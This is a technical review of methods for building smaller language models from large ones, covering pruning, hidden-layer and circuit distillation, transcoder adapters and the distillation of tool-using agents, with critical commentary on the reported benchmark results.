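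Zhou and colleagues therefore select neurons across all the experts. They intend their pruned models for several domains at once, so they don't test how small a single-domain specialist could be. Keeping 75% of the neurons preserved 91–98% of average performance, depending on the model. On GLM-4.7-Flash, their method scored 2.9 points higher over eleven tasks than REAP, which removes whole experts. Keeping half the neurons reduced GPU memory by 36–43%.

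### Chantless and the size of a file

Deus Experiments' *How do models lose weight without crying?* reports some of the most striking reductions. Its method, Chantless, runs a frozen model on examples of a task and searches for the parts that contribute. It keeps the most useful parts at full strength, keeps others partially and drops the rest. It also stores weights at lower precision, so a small file size may come more from rounding the weights than from removing parts.

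The classifier comes from Inkling 2 Mini, a mixture-of-experts model, and keeps 48 of the 128 experts in each of 24 layers. Its file takes up 4.17 GiB (about 4.5 GB), or 8.58% of the size of the full model stored at 16 bits per weight. On the ClsBench test, the classifier finds 98.67% of the items it should flag and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It found 98.33% before a later adjustment, which used feedback to set 424 rows of weights to zero and left the file size unchanged.

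Deletion accounts for the smaller part of this reduction. Keeping 48 of 128 experts leaves 37.5% of the expert weights, so if Deus Experiments deleted nothing else, deletion could shrink the file by a factor of at most 2.7. To reach 8.58%, lower precision must shrink it by a further factor of at least 4.4, to an average of at most 3.7 bits per weight.

The 16-bit baseline also overstates the saving a user would see. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026), the model has about 26 billion parameters, and its developer already ships the expert weights in 4-bit and 8-bit formats. The full model would take up about 13 GB if all its weights were stored at 4 bits. The classifier is roughly a third of that size, which is still a useful saving.

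The terminal agent, which completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, comes from Qwen3.8-27B. Deus Experiments reports that it scores 77.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 74.7% for the full model, and that its file is 19.60 GB, or 35.87% of the 16-bit size. The file size alone doesn't show that anything was deleted, because storing every weight of the full model at 5.7 bits would give the same size.

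The higher score is weak evidence of an improvement. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks (Buchanan, Linderman and Re, *Benchmarks as Software*), so a gain of 3.1 points is fewer than three tasks and could easily be chance. Scores also depend on the software that connects the model to the terminal. Vals AI lists the full Qwen model at 58.4% with Terminus 2, a standard program for this, which is about 16 points below Deus Experiments' baseline. The agent's 77.8% is therefore comparable only with other scores from the same set-up.

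Comparing the extracted model with a lower-precision copy of the whole model that has the same file size would isolate the benefit of choosing parts for a task. Deus Experiments comes close to this with a 1.95 GB function-calling model made from Gemma 4 E2B. On 418 cases that the full model had answered correctly, the extracted model gave the same answer 97.13% of the time, 44 percentage points more often than a standard low-precision version of Gemma. But the two files differ in size, as the company notes, so some of that gap may come from the number of bits.

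## Training a student to match the teacher's internal components

Pruning and extraction build a small model from the large model's own parts. A student with a different design and random starting weights has none of those parts, but it can learn to imitate them. Ordinary distillation doesn't train it to imitate them, because the loss compares only output probabilities. In *OWLET* (2026), which distills a video language model, training on outputs alone brought the student's predictions closer to the teacher's, but the pattern of similarities among its hidden vectors remained different from the teacher's. Some methods therefore add a loss that compares the two models' internals.

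### Comparing vectors of different widths

If a student's hidden vector has 640 coordinates and its teacher's has 2,560, there is no direct way to subtract one from the other. The usual solution is an adapter, a matrix $W$ that trains along with the student and maps its vector to the teacher's width. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, use a loss of the form

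$$L_{\text{hidden}} = \left\lVert \frac{h_T}{\lVert h_T\rVert} - \frac{W h_S}{\lVert W h_S\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

where $h_T$ and $h_S$ are the teacher's and student's vectors for the same token. They divide by the lengths because the residual stream in Gemma models grows with depth, so a student with fewer layers can't reach the teacher's scale.

The adapter can hide a poor match between student and teacher. Suppose the teacher's vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the question in the prompt is about keys and −1 if it is about a phone, and the second is 1 for box A and −1 for box C. The student stores the first coordinate at full strength but the second as only 0.01 or −0.01. An adapter that multiplies the second coordinate by 100 reproduces the teacher's vector exactly, so the loss is zero. But the finished student doesn't include the adapter, so its later layers receive only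 a faint signal about the box.

*Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in image classifiers by allowing only orthogonal adapters, which can rotate or reflect a vector but not stretch it, so the student has to learn the right strengths itself.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no adapter. It compares how each model groups a set of $m$ inputs. Let $X$ hold the student's vectors and $Y$ the teacher's, with one row per input. The tables $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ contain the dot product of every pair of inputs, so both are $m \times m$ whatever the widths of the models. With $H = I - \frac1m \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which subtracts the averages,

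$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\;\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

The CKA score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating all of a model's vectors or scaling them equally doesn't change it. For the four prompts in the example that combine two objects with two boxes, the teacher's dot products are 2 for a prompt with itself, 0 for prompts that share one attribute and −2 for prompts that share neither. The student's are about 1 for the same object and −1 for different ones. The CKA is $16/\sqrt{16 \times 32} \approx 0.71$, which is below 1 and so shows the mismatch that the adapter hid. Chormai and colleagues prove that a loss of zero with their orthogonal adapter implies a CKA of 1 with the part of the teacher's vector they match. A loss of zero with an ordinary adapter does not guarantee this.

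CKA can also serve as a training loss. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) applies it to whole layers of a low-precision student and rescales it at each step to the size of the output loss, which removes the need to choose a weight. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) cautions that CKA scores depend on the test inputs, so comparisons mean little unless they use the same texts.

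### Hidden-layer distillation in pretraining

In May 2026, Guigon and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether matching a hidden layer improves pretraining when every method gets the same compute. Their teacher was a 3.4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The students started from random weights. Those with 123 million parameters trained on up to 108 billion tokens, and those with 735 million trained on up to 168 billion. The hidden-layer loss compared the student's middle layer with the teacher's.

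One method, joint training, added this loss to ordinary distillation throughout. The other, sequential training, spent the first 1–5% of the compute teaching the lower half of the student to match the teacher's middle layer, then switched to ordinary distillation. With the best settings for each method, the results were:

| Training method | Loss on web text, 123M | Loss on web text, 735M | HellaSwag errors, 123M | HellaSwag errors, 735M |
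|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 3.063 | 2.639 | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Outputs only | 3.005 | 2.609 | 62.2% | 42.8% |
| Outputs and hidden layer, joint | 3.005 | 2.608 | 63.0% | 43.0% |
| Hidden layer first, then outputs | 3.000 | 2.607 | 62.6% | 42.6% |

Ordinary distillation lowered the larger student's loss by 0.030, and sequential training lowered it by only another 0.002. The gain appeared at every combination of settings the two methods shared, so it is probably real. But the gain was largest where ordinary distillation worked badly and almost disappeared where ordinary distillation worked well. It also didn't carry over consistently to other tests. On Wikipedia text, sequential training gave the smaller student a clearly lower loss (2.875 versus 2.984) and the larger one a slightly higher loss.

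Many earlier studies reported larger benefits. Guigon and colleagues suggest that those studies often compared the methods at equal numbers of training tokens instead of equal compute, and tuned the new method more carefully than the ordinary one. Most also used pretrained models, and pretraining gives the student's vectors a useful structure before matching begins.

The student's starting point seems to matter. Kovalev and Tikhomirov's pruned Qwen model recovered most of its lost score with hidden-layer matching and none with output matching alone, but it had inherited the teacher's weights and needed no adapter. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) likewise found a hidden-layer loss most useful in some cases where teacher and student shared an architecture. The choice of layers can also matter. For models of the same family, *Latent-MOPD* (2026)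 got better results on most of nine benchmarks by matching the last three layers than by matching only the last. For a student trained from scratch, Guigon and colleagues' results give little reason to match the middle layer.

### Circuit distillation

Much of a layer is irrelevant to any one task. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) match only the attention heads that matter for a chosen task. Their teacher is Llama 3 8B, and their students are the 1B and 3B versions.

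The researchers chose two tasks whose circuits others had already studied. In entity tracking, the model reads which object is in which box, such as keys in box C and a phone in box A, then completes a sentence about what one of the boxes contains. The theory-of-mind task tests whether the model can track a false belief. Sarah puts a book in a drawer and leaves, Tom moves it to a shelf, and the model has to say where Sarah thinks it is. The researchers first fine-tuned the teacher. For entity tracking they used arithmetic, which others had found to strengthen the relevant circuit, and for theory of mind they used general instructions.

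The method has three steps:

1. **Find the relevant heads.** For entity tracking, the researchers run the model on a normal prompt and on one with the boxes and objects scrambled. They copy one head's output from the scrambled run into the normal run and measure how far the probability of the right answer falls. They start with heads that affect the answer directly, then work back to the heads that feed them. For theory of mind, they replace each head's output with its average and keep the heads whose loss does the most damage.

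2. **Pair student heads with teacher heads.** Let $P_s$ be the student's normal accuracy, $P_s(h_s)$ its accuracy with head $h_s$ ablated, and $P_t(h_t)$ the teacher's accuracy with head $h_t$ ablated. The two ablation scores are

$$\Delta_s(h_s) = P_s - P_s(h_s), \qquad \Delta_t(h_t) = P_s - P_t(h_t)$$

   Each student head gets the teacher head with the smallest difference $|\Delta_s(h_s) - \Delta_t(h_t)|$.

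3. **Train the paired heads to behave alike.** The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{c} \big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(K_s^{(c)}, K_t^{(c)})\big)$$

   where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the cross-entropy on the teacher's answers, $c$ runs over the pairs, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The CKA compares the heads' outputs at the last token of each prompt. Only the student's circuit heads change, which are 11–15% of its heads.

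The accuracies were:

| Training method | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Same, plus CKA between whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
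| Same, plus CKA between random pairs of heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Same, plus CKA between matched heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 8B teacher | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

On entity tracking, circuit distillation raised the 3B student's score from 0.72 to 0.82. Ordinary distillation, which trains on the teacher's answers, reached 0.78, as did training on the teacher's full output probabilities. Pairing heads at random left the student at 0.63, below its score before training, so a CKA loss can hurt performance when it connects the wrong heads.

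The gains over ordinary distillation were statistically significant, but the test accounts only for variation between questions, not between training runs. The researchers also used one learning rate for every method, so a better-tuned ordinary method might close the gap. Guigon and colleagues raise the same possibility about earlier work.

Fine-tuning the students directly on the arithmetic data used for the teacher is simpler than circuit distillation and did about as well on entity tracking, scoring 0.77 for the 1B model and 0.83 for the 3B. On theory of mind, Meta's own instruction-tuned models scored 0.65 at 1B and 0.69 at 3B, above the circuit-distilled students, though Meta trained them on far more than this task. So these experiments don't show that circuit distillation is the best way to get an accurate small model.

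The results better support circuit distillation as a way to control where a skill sits in the model. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit-distilled 3B student still scored 0.79 on entity tracking, compared with 0.71 for the student from ordinary distillation and 0.75 for the one fine-tuned on arithmetic. Someone who later wants to inspect or edit the skill would have fewer places to look.

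Wadhwa and colleagues state that the developer must have access to the teacher's internals, know a circuit that plausibly produces the skill, and have a student that can already perform the skill weakly. The student needs some initial ability because ablating a head in a student that can't do the task at all reveals nothing about what the head contributes. The method therefore can't supply a missing ability, and finding the circuit is still hard for most useful tasks.

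### Whether an equal drop means an equal function

The pairing rule doesn't quite do what its description suggests. Both ablation scores start from the student's accuracy $P_s$, so it cancels:

$$|\Delta_s(h_s) - \Delta_t(h_t)| = |P_t(h_t) - P_s(h_s)|$$

The rule matches heads by how accurate each model is after ablation, not by how much its accuracy drops. Suppose ablating a head takes the 1B student from 0.68 to 0.60, a drop of 0.08. A teacher head that causes the same drop takes the teacher from 0.85 to 0.77, so the two heads are 0.17 apart under the rule. A perfect match would have to take the teacher down to 0.60, about three times the drop. If no single ablation took the teacher below 0.68, every student head whose ablation lowers accuracy would be matched to the same teacher head, the one whose ablation lowers the teacher's accuracy most.

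Even truly equal drops would be weak evidence that two heads have the same function. In entity tracking, one head may find the right box and another may fetch the object from it. Removing either head ruins the answer, so both could cause the same drop.

Measurements on the 1B student support this. Before training, the 34 matched pairs were barely more alike than other pairs of circuit heads, with an average CKA of 0.37 compared with 0.30–0.35 for pairs the rule had not matched. The researchers also used the scrambled-prompt test to rank heads by their direct effect on the answer. The correlation between the ranks of student heads and their partners was only 0.18.

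Training then made the matched pairs much more alike. On new prompts, their CKA rose to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on the teacher's answers alone, and their rank correlation rose to 0.55, compared with 0.27. The rise in rank correlation is stronger evidence that the student learned part of the teacher's mechanism, because the loss doesn't include a head's effect on the answer. In three pairs whose heads were already good at fetching the object, the student heads' attention to the correct object rose from 0.37 to 0.56. The researchers picked those pairs for their strength, so this result is weak evidence about the other 31.

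It is unclear why random pairing does so much damage if the matched pairs were hardly more similar than random ones to begin with. A matching rule that compared what heads attend to, as well as how much the model's performance depends on them, might work even better.

### What ordinary students drop, merge and rely on

Without such guidance, a student may perform the same task using quite different internal computations from its teacher's. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT2. The task was to continue a numbered list such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They scored each model by the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number given, then measured how much this score fell when they ablated a component.

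DistilGPT2 lacks some of the components of its teacher, GPT-2. One is an early head that tracks previous numbers and repeated words. DistilBERT, a student of BERT, also lacks its teacher's version of this head. Another component missing from DistilGPT2 is an MLP that pushes GPT-2 towards mistakenly repeating the last number, so dropping a component can be an improvement.

Other components had merged. The MLPs in GPT-2's layers 9 and 10 both help to produce the next number, and one MLP in the student resembles both of them, with cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69. (The layer numbers start from zero.)

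The heads that survived had become more important:

| What the head does | Change in GPT-2's score when ablated | Change in DistilGPT2's score when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks earlier numbers and repeated words | −28% | No such head |
| Detects the number sequence | −33% | −88% |
| Moves the numbers to the last token | −42% | −73% |
| Works out the next number | −35% | −78% |

Ablating a single head or MLP lowered DistilGPT2's score by 12.2% on average, compared with 3.1% for GPT-2. The averages were 16.9% for DistilBERT and 6.3% for BERT, and 2.2% for Minitron 4B and 0.8% for its teacher, Llama 3.1 8B. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so spreading the same total damage over half as many components would double the average. The average instead rose by a factor of 2.6 to 4, which suggests that the students have also lost some backup components. Some components didn't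 fit this pattern. For example, ablating the last MLP lowered BERT's score by 77% but DistilBERT's by only 5%.

Pruning or editing a distilled model is therefore likely to do more damage per component than in the teacher. The ablations don't test whether these students also perform worse on unfamiliar text, but one result suggests they might. When the list used number words instead of digits, GPT-2 still favored the right answer, while DistilGPT2 favored repeating the last word. But DistilGPT2 is a weaker model in general, and the study doesn't compare it with a model of the same size trained without a teacher, so the fragility could come from small size rather than distillation.

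Haskins and Adams also propose a single score for how closely a student's components follow the teacher's:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\big(1 - |t_i - s_i|\big)$$

The score pairs each of the teacher's $n$ components with the most similar student component, and $q_i$ is the similarity of pair $i$. The damage from ablating the teacher's component is $t_i$ and the damage from ablating the student's is $s_i$, each divided by the largest damage in its own model. On the number task, the Llama teacher and student scored 0.98, the GPT-2 models 0.95 and the BERT models 0.89. High scores are easy to get because most components hardly matter in either model, which makes $t_i$ and $s_i$ almost equal. The GPT-2 models still scored 0.94 on number words, the task where the student ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

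### Transcoder adapters

Some students are as large as the model they started from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and learned to reason at length from 800,000 answers written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) built an interpretable model of how this training changed the MLPs.

They take the reasoning model, put the base model's original MLPs back, and add a transcoder beside each one:

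$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}^{\text{base}}_\ell(h'_\ell) + T_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the residual stream after the reasoning model's attention, and only the transcoder $T_\ell$ is trained. $T_\ell$ should output zero wherever reasoning training did not change an MLP's behaviour. The adapters therefore need an average of only 0.1 to 10 active features per token, depending on the sparsity penalty, while transcoders that imitate a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200.

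The training loss compares the outputs and hidden vectors of the adapted model with those of the real reasoning model. It also includes a bridging loss, which takes the hidden vector from partway through one model, runs it through the remaining layers of the other, and checks the final prediction. All the adapters train together, so later ones could learn to correct earlier ones' errors instead of imitating their own layers. The bridging loss discourages this because it also tests the later adapters on vectors from the real model, which don't contain those errors. Replacing only some of the layers always diverged less from the real model than replacing all of them, so the adapters don't seem to rely on such corrections.

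Replacing the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's, without adapters, changed its most likely next token 28.5% of the time. Adding the sparsest adapters reduced this to 13.6%, and the densest reduced it to 9.2%. Fully retraining the MLPs on the same data gave 8.5%, only slightly better than the densest of the readable adapters.

In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. With 1.4 active features per token, average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks was 55.2%, compared with 29.4% without adapters. Much of the remaining gap probably arose because a different reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the training texts. Fully retraining the MLPs left a similar gap, and adapters for QwQ-32B itself nearly matched its accuracy. About 8% of the 7B adapters' answers collapsed into repetition,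 compared with 0.2% for the real model.

The 7B adapter has about 229,000 features. A language model sorted them by the texts that activated them most strongly, and Hu and colleagues then removed each group and had the model answer the benchmark questions again:

| Feature group | Approximate share of features | Change in accuracy when removed | Change in answer length when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
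| General language, such as punctuation and common words | 48% | −2.7 points | −2,240 tokens |
| Technical content in mathematics, science and code | 37% | −1.7 points | −1,186 tokens |
| Reasoning behaviour, such as "Wait" or revisiting an assumption | 9% | −2.9 points | −4,422 tokens |

Removing the reasoning features shortened the full adapter's answers by 61%, from an average of 7,216 tokens. Most of the changes seem to concern ordinary language and technical material, although the feature labels are rough. Identifying a feature's examples from its description was 82–84% accurate for the strongest examples but only 69–73% accurate for a random sample, compared with 50% for guessing.

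Hu and colleagues then traced one habit, hesitation, through a competition problem. After the model reached the correct answer, 70, its most likely next word was "Wait". The attribution graph linked this prediction to features that promote hesitation words and to others that respond only to the prompt's formatting. No adapter feature appeared to check the answer or represent doubt. Training seems to have added a trigger for hesitation that uses the base model's existing representations, though the base MLPs may still do some checking.

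There are 5,623 features of these two kinds, about 2.5% of the total. Removing them cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers. Accuracy held steady on three benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark. Adding only these features to the model with base MLPs restored the full rate of "wait" and about three quarters of the length, while adding either kind alone did much less.

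Suppressing the same features in the real reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the adapter found a mechanism the reasoning model uses. However, the adapter does not explain how reasoning training changed attention and the token vectors, because the adapted model takes these directly from the reasoning model.

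## Building small agents from a large model

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model reads a task, chooses an action such as searching a manual or running a command, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model, reusable resources such as saved notes and programs, and the harness, which is the software that assembles prompts, runs tools and handles retries. The survey calls the record of one run a trace.

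In the worked example, a coding agent updates a project for a new version of a library. It replaces an outdated function everywhere. A first test passes, but the full test suite fails, so the agent undoes the change, writes a narrower fix and reruns the suite. To do this, it has to write commands that the tools accept, keep track of what it has changed, and recover from its own mistakes. A model that answers single questions well can still fail at such tasks because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and any mistake makes the whole task fail, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. If the agent repairs half of its mistakes, the success rate rises to 60%.

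Developers can make an agent cheaper by building a smaller model from parts of the large one, as with pruning and Puzzle. They can also leave the large model whole and hand some of its calls to separate small models.

### Giving each job to a specialist

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA argue for dividing the work. They count a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Their procedure for converting an existing agent has six steps:

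1. Log the agent's model calls, except those that talk directly to the user.
2. Remove private data. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are usually enough to fine-tune a small model.
3. Cluster the calls to find recurring jobs, such as recognising what a user wants or summarising one type of document.
4. Choose a small model for each job.
5. Fine-tune it on that job's examples, possibly with distillation from the large model.
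6. Retrain the specialists, and the router that assigns calls to them, as new data arrives.

Belcak and colleagues argue for small models partly because of running costs, which they put at 10 to 30 times lower for a 7-billion-parameter model than for one with 70–175 billion. They also argue that agents use only a narrow range of a large model's abilities, and that a specialist trained on a single output format is less likely to break the code that reads its answers. After reviewing three open-source agents, they estimated that specialists could handle about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. They based these estimates on the agents' designs and didn't run any replacements.

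One objection to using small models in agents is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can close the gap, that small models can reason for longer on the same compute, and that agents already break hard problems into simple ones. The last reply works for sorting requests but less well for writing code, which can stay hard no matter how finely an agent divides the work.

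Another objection is that a provider can keep a large model's servers busy with requests from many customers, while a small specialist model's server may sit idle and still need maintenance. Belcak and colleagues accept that this could cancel the savings in some cases.

### Testing the division of work

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested the idea on a working home-automation agent that makes five kinds of model call. They ran nine models on 280 cases. Seven of the models ran locally, and the other two were hosted Claude models:

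| Job | Best local model | Its accuracy | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting requests by type | Qwen3.5 4B | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| Classifying home-management requests | Gemma 4 E4B | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| Turning requests into device commands | Gemma 4 12B | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| Planning an automation | Gemma 4 26B | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Writing code for it | Gemma 4 12B | 84.0% | 100.0% |

In a case-by-case comparison of Gemma 4 26B with Sonnet 5, only the difference in code writing was statistically significant. Device commands were not among the hard calls, but they accounted for 81% of the hosted cost because each prompt lists every device in the building.

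The researchers then ran the agent in a real building, where one person judged the results. The agent solved 39 of 43 cases when it used Sonnet only for planning and code. It solved as many when it used Sonnet for everything, but the limited use cost only 28% as much. When everything ran locally, the agent solved 35. These totals leave out three cases affected by faults outside the models.

Gemma 4 E2B had a safety problem that average accuracy did not show. It sent commands in response to 87% of requests for devices that the building didn't have, while Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list of commands every time. Restricting the output to real devices would not have solved this problem, because 53 of the 70 commands that models sent in response to such requests named a real device, but the wrong one.

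This is good evidence for assigning different calls to different models, but Kasnesis and colleagues used ready-made models rather than training specialists. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, trained specialists for an agent that fills home-care shifts by deciding whether to offer each caregiver the shift. The training data was 11,621 decisions GPT-5.4-nano had made in real use. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B matched 91.3% of held-out decisions and always produced a valid tool call. Without fine-tuning, 23% of its outputs were malformed. Even after fine-tuning, 12% of the 4B version's outputs were malformed, too many for practical use.

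When Wang reran GPT-5.4-nano on a sample of the original prompts, it matched its recorded decisions only 72.7% of the time. Wang treats this as random noise in the teacher, but noise alone can't explain both this figure and the student's match rate. If a teacher gives its usual answer with probability $m$, two runs agree with probability $m^2+(1-m)^2$, so 72.7% agreement means that $m$ is about 0.84. Even a student that always gave the teacher's usual answer would then match only about 84% of the recorded decisions. The recorded decisions must differ systematically from the new ones, perhaps because Wang filtered out rejections that lacked a firm reason.

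A blinded check by a professional scheduler is therefore better evidence. Where the student disagreed with the recorded decision, the scheduler sided with the student in 48 of 77 cases. When the results are weighted to represent all the test cases, the student's accuracy was 88.8% and the teacher's 86.6%. However, the student approved 27% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 20% for the teacher.

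The student would cost an estimated \$0.19–0.38 per thousand decisions, compared with \$1.90–7.70 for the teacher. The student's estimate assumes that its GPU is always busy, and the second objection is to this assumption. The student was not yet handling live decisions.

Wang adds a useful step to NVIDIA's procedure by settling the agent's behaviour with changes to the large model's prompt before training a specialist. In an early version, a one-line change to the prompt raised the number of approved caregivers from 2 to 40 out of 49. Retraining a small model after every such change would be slow.

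Changing the harness may also help. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that small models often do badly in a harness designed for large ones, but that a small model with an adapted harness can match a large one at 8% of the cost.

### Training a student on complete runs

A specialist trained on single calls doesn't learn to carry out a whole task. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, trained students on complete traces. Their teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, answered 1,000 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia and 2,000 mathematics problems. At each step, it wrote a thought and some Python code, then read the result of running the code. The researchers discarded traces with wrong answers and fine-tuned students of four sizes with the loss

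$$L=-\sum_t \log p_S(r_t,a_t\mid x,\tau_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $r_t$ and $a_t$ are the thought and action at step $t$, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that came before. The student reads the tools' results but doesn't learn to predict them. On a legal benchmark, *AgentTune* (2026) reports a score of 45.8 for a small student trained this way, 4.8 points more than for one that also learned to predict the results.

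Kang and colleagues compared this with training students on the teacher's written reasoning without tools. The scores are averages over eight tests, four factual and four mathematical:

| Student | Used as an agent, no distillation | Trained on written reasoning | Trained on agent traces | Agent traces with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.8 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | 7.9 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
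| 3B | 21.2 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 36.5 | 33.5 | 39.9 | 42.6 |

The teacher scored 46.0 as an agent. The first addition begins each of the teacher's traces with the opening of an ordinary step-by-step answer. The second has the student write eight versions of each action, discards any that cause errors, and chooses the most common result among the rest. The second addition reduces errors from invalid code, especially for the smallest students, but requires generating about eight times as much text.

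With both additions, each of the three smaller students matched or beat the next larger student trained on written reasoning. Part of the advantage comes from access to Wikipedia. When the 1.5B reasoning student also received retrieved passages, it scored 24.6, more than the 0.5B agent. The agents were limited to five steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about long tasks.

### Learning from the student's own mistakes

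Training on the teacher's traces has the same weakness as training Puzzle's pieces on clean vectors from the parent. After a student makes a mistake, it must continue from a situation that its training data rarely covers. *ATOD* (2026) describes how on-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student act and using the teacher's token probabilities to correct it.

Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, separate two choices that this method usually combines. Either model can produce the history, meaning the steps taken so far, and either can write the next action. In all four combinations, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of that action. For Qwen3-8B, the success rates were:

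| Training data | Questions using tools | Office tasks | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 7.0% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Teacher's history and action | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Student's history, teacher's action | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Teacher's history, student's action | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Student's history and action | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

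Having the teacher continue from the student's history gave the best result in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and environment. Between 83% and 85% of the sampled student histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with 14–19% of the teacher's, so the student saw many more examples of recovery. Among trained 14B students restarted from histories that contained errors, those trained this way were also the best at correcting the error and finishing the task.

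When the 8B student had also written the first half of a flawed command, the teacher's continuation was appropriate only 56% of the time, compared with 80% when the teacher wrote the whole action. Still, adding a small share of data produced entirely by the student to the other kinds improved training.

The teacher is the same model as the student, but is given extra written guidance on how to do the tasks. The experiment therefore shows how to teach agent behaviour, but not how much of it a smaller model would retain.

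### A factory agent from a pruned model

In *Measurement-Driven Sub-Network Selection for On-Premise Retrieval-Augmented Factory Agents* (September 2026), Rizeakos, Paisios and colleagues cut a smaller model out of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained it to answer factory workers' questions about a milling machine. The model chooses between searching the machine's manual and calling a separate vision model that counts people in a camera image, then writes an answer from the result.

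They first train the full model together with smaller versions of itself, which have fewer layers or narrower MLPs and use slices of the same weights. There are 11 candidates, including the full model, with 2.20 to 3.21 billion parameters. Each training step uses the full model and three candidates drawn at random, with the loss

$$L=\mathrm{CE}(y,p_{\text{full}})+\sum_{i=1}^{3}\Big[0.8\,\mathrm{CE}(y,p_i)+0.2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{full}}\,\|\,p_i)\Big]$$

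where $y$ is the correct token and $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_i$ are the predictions of the full model and candidate $i$. The full model acts as the teacher, and one training run prepares all the candidates.

Rizeakos and colleagues then train every candidate on the manual. They split its 187 pages into 1,460 overlapping passages and generate 686 training questions. The original Llama model answers each question from four retrieved passages. Each candidate learns from those answers with the standard distillation loss, which uses a temperature of 2 and weights the answer's tokens and the original model's probabilities equally. For about half the questions, the researchers replace one or two passages with less relevant ones so that the candidate learns to ignore distractions.

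Finally, they measure each candidate's answer quality $Q$ and its speed $T$ on the target device, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and choose the candidate with the lowest value of

$$0.5\,(1-Q)+0.5\,(1-T)$$

Lower scores are better, so the rule prefers a candidate with a quality of 0.5 and a speed of 0.8, which scores 0.35, to one with a quality of 0.9 and a speed of 0.3, which scores 0.40. To keep speed from outweighing quality too easily, the rule excludes candidates that retain less than 80% of the original model's score on a general science test. Without this limit, the rule would have chosen a faster model on one device that retained only 74%.

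The selected model has 2.77 billion parameters, 14% fewer than the original. On 633 new questions, the results were:

| Model | Parameters | File size | Judged answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with retrieval | 3.21B | 2.42 GB | 0.848 |
| Selected sub-network, before training on the manual | 2.77B | 2.1 GB | 0.732 |
| After training on the manual | 2.77B | 2.1 GB | 0.809 |

Training on the manual recovered two thirds of the lost quality. The quality scores average a language model's ratings of how relevant an answer is, how faithful it is to the retrieved passages and how well it uses them, so they are not accuracy scores.

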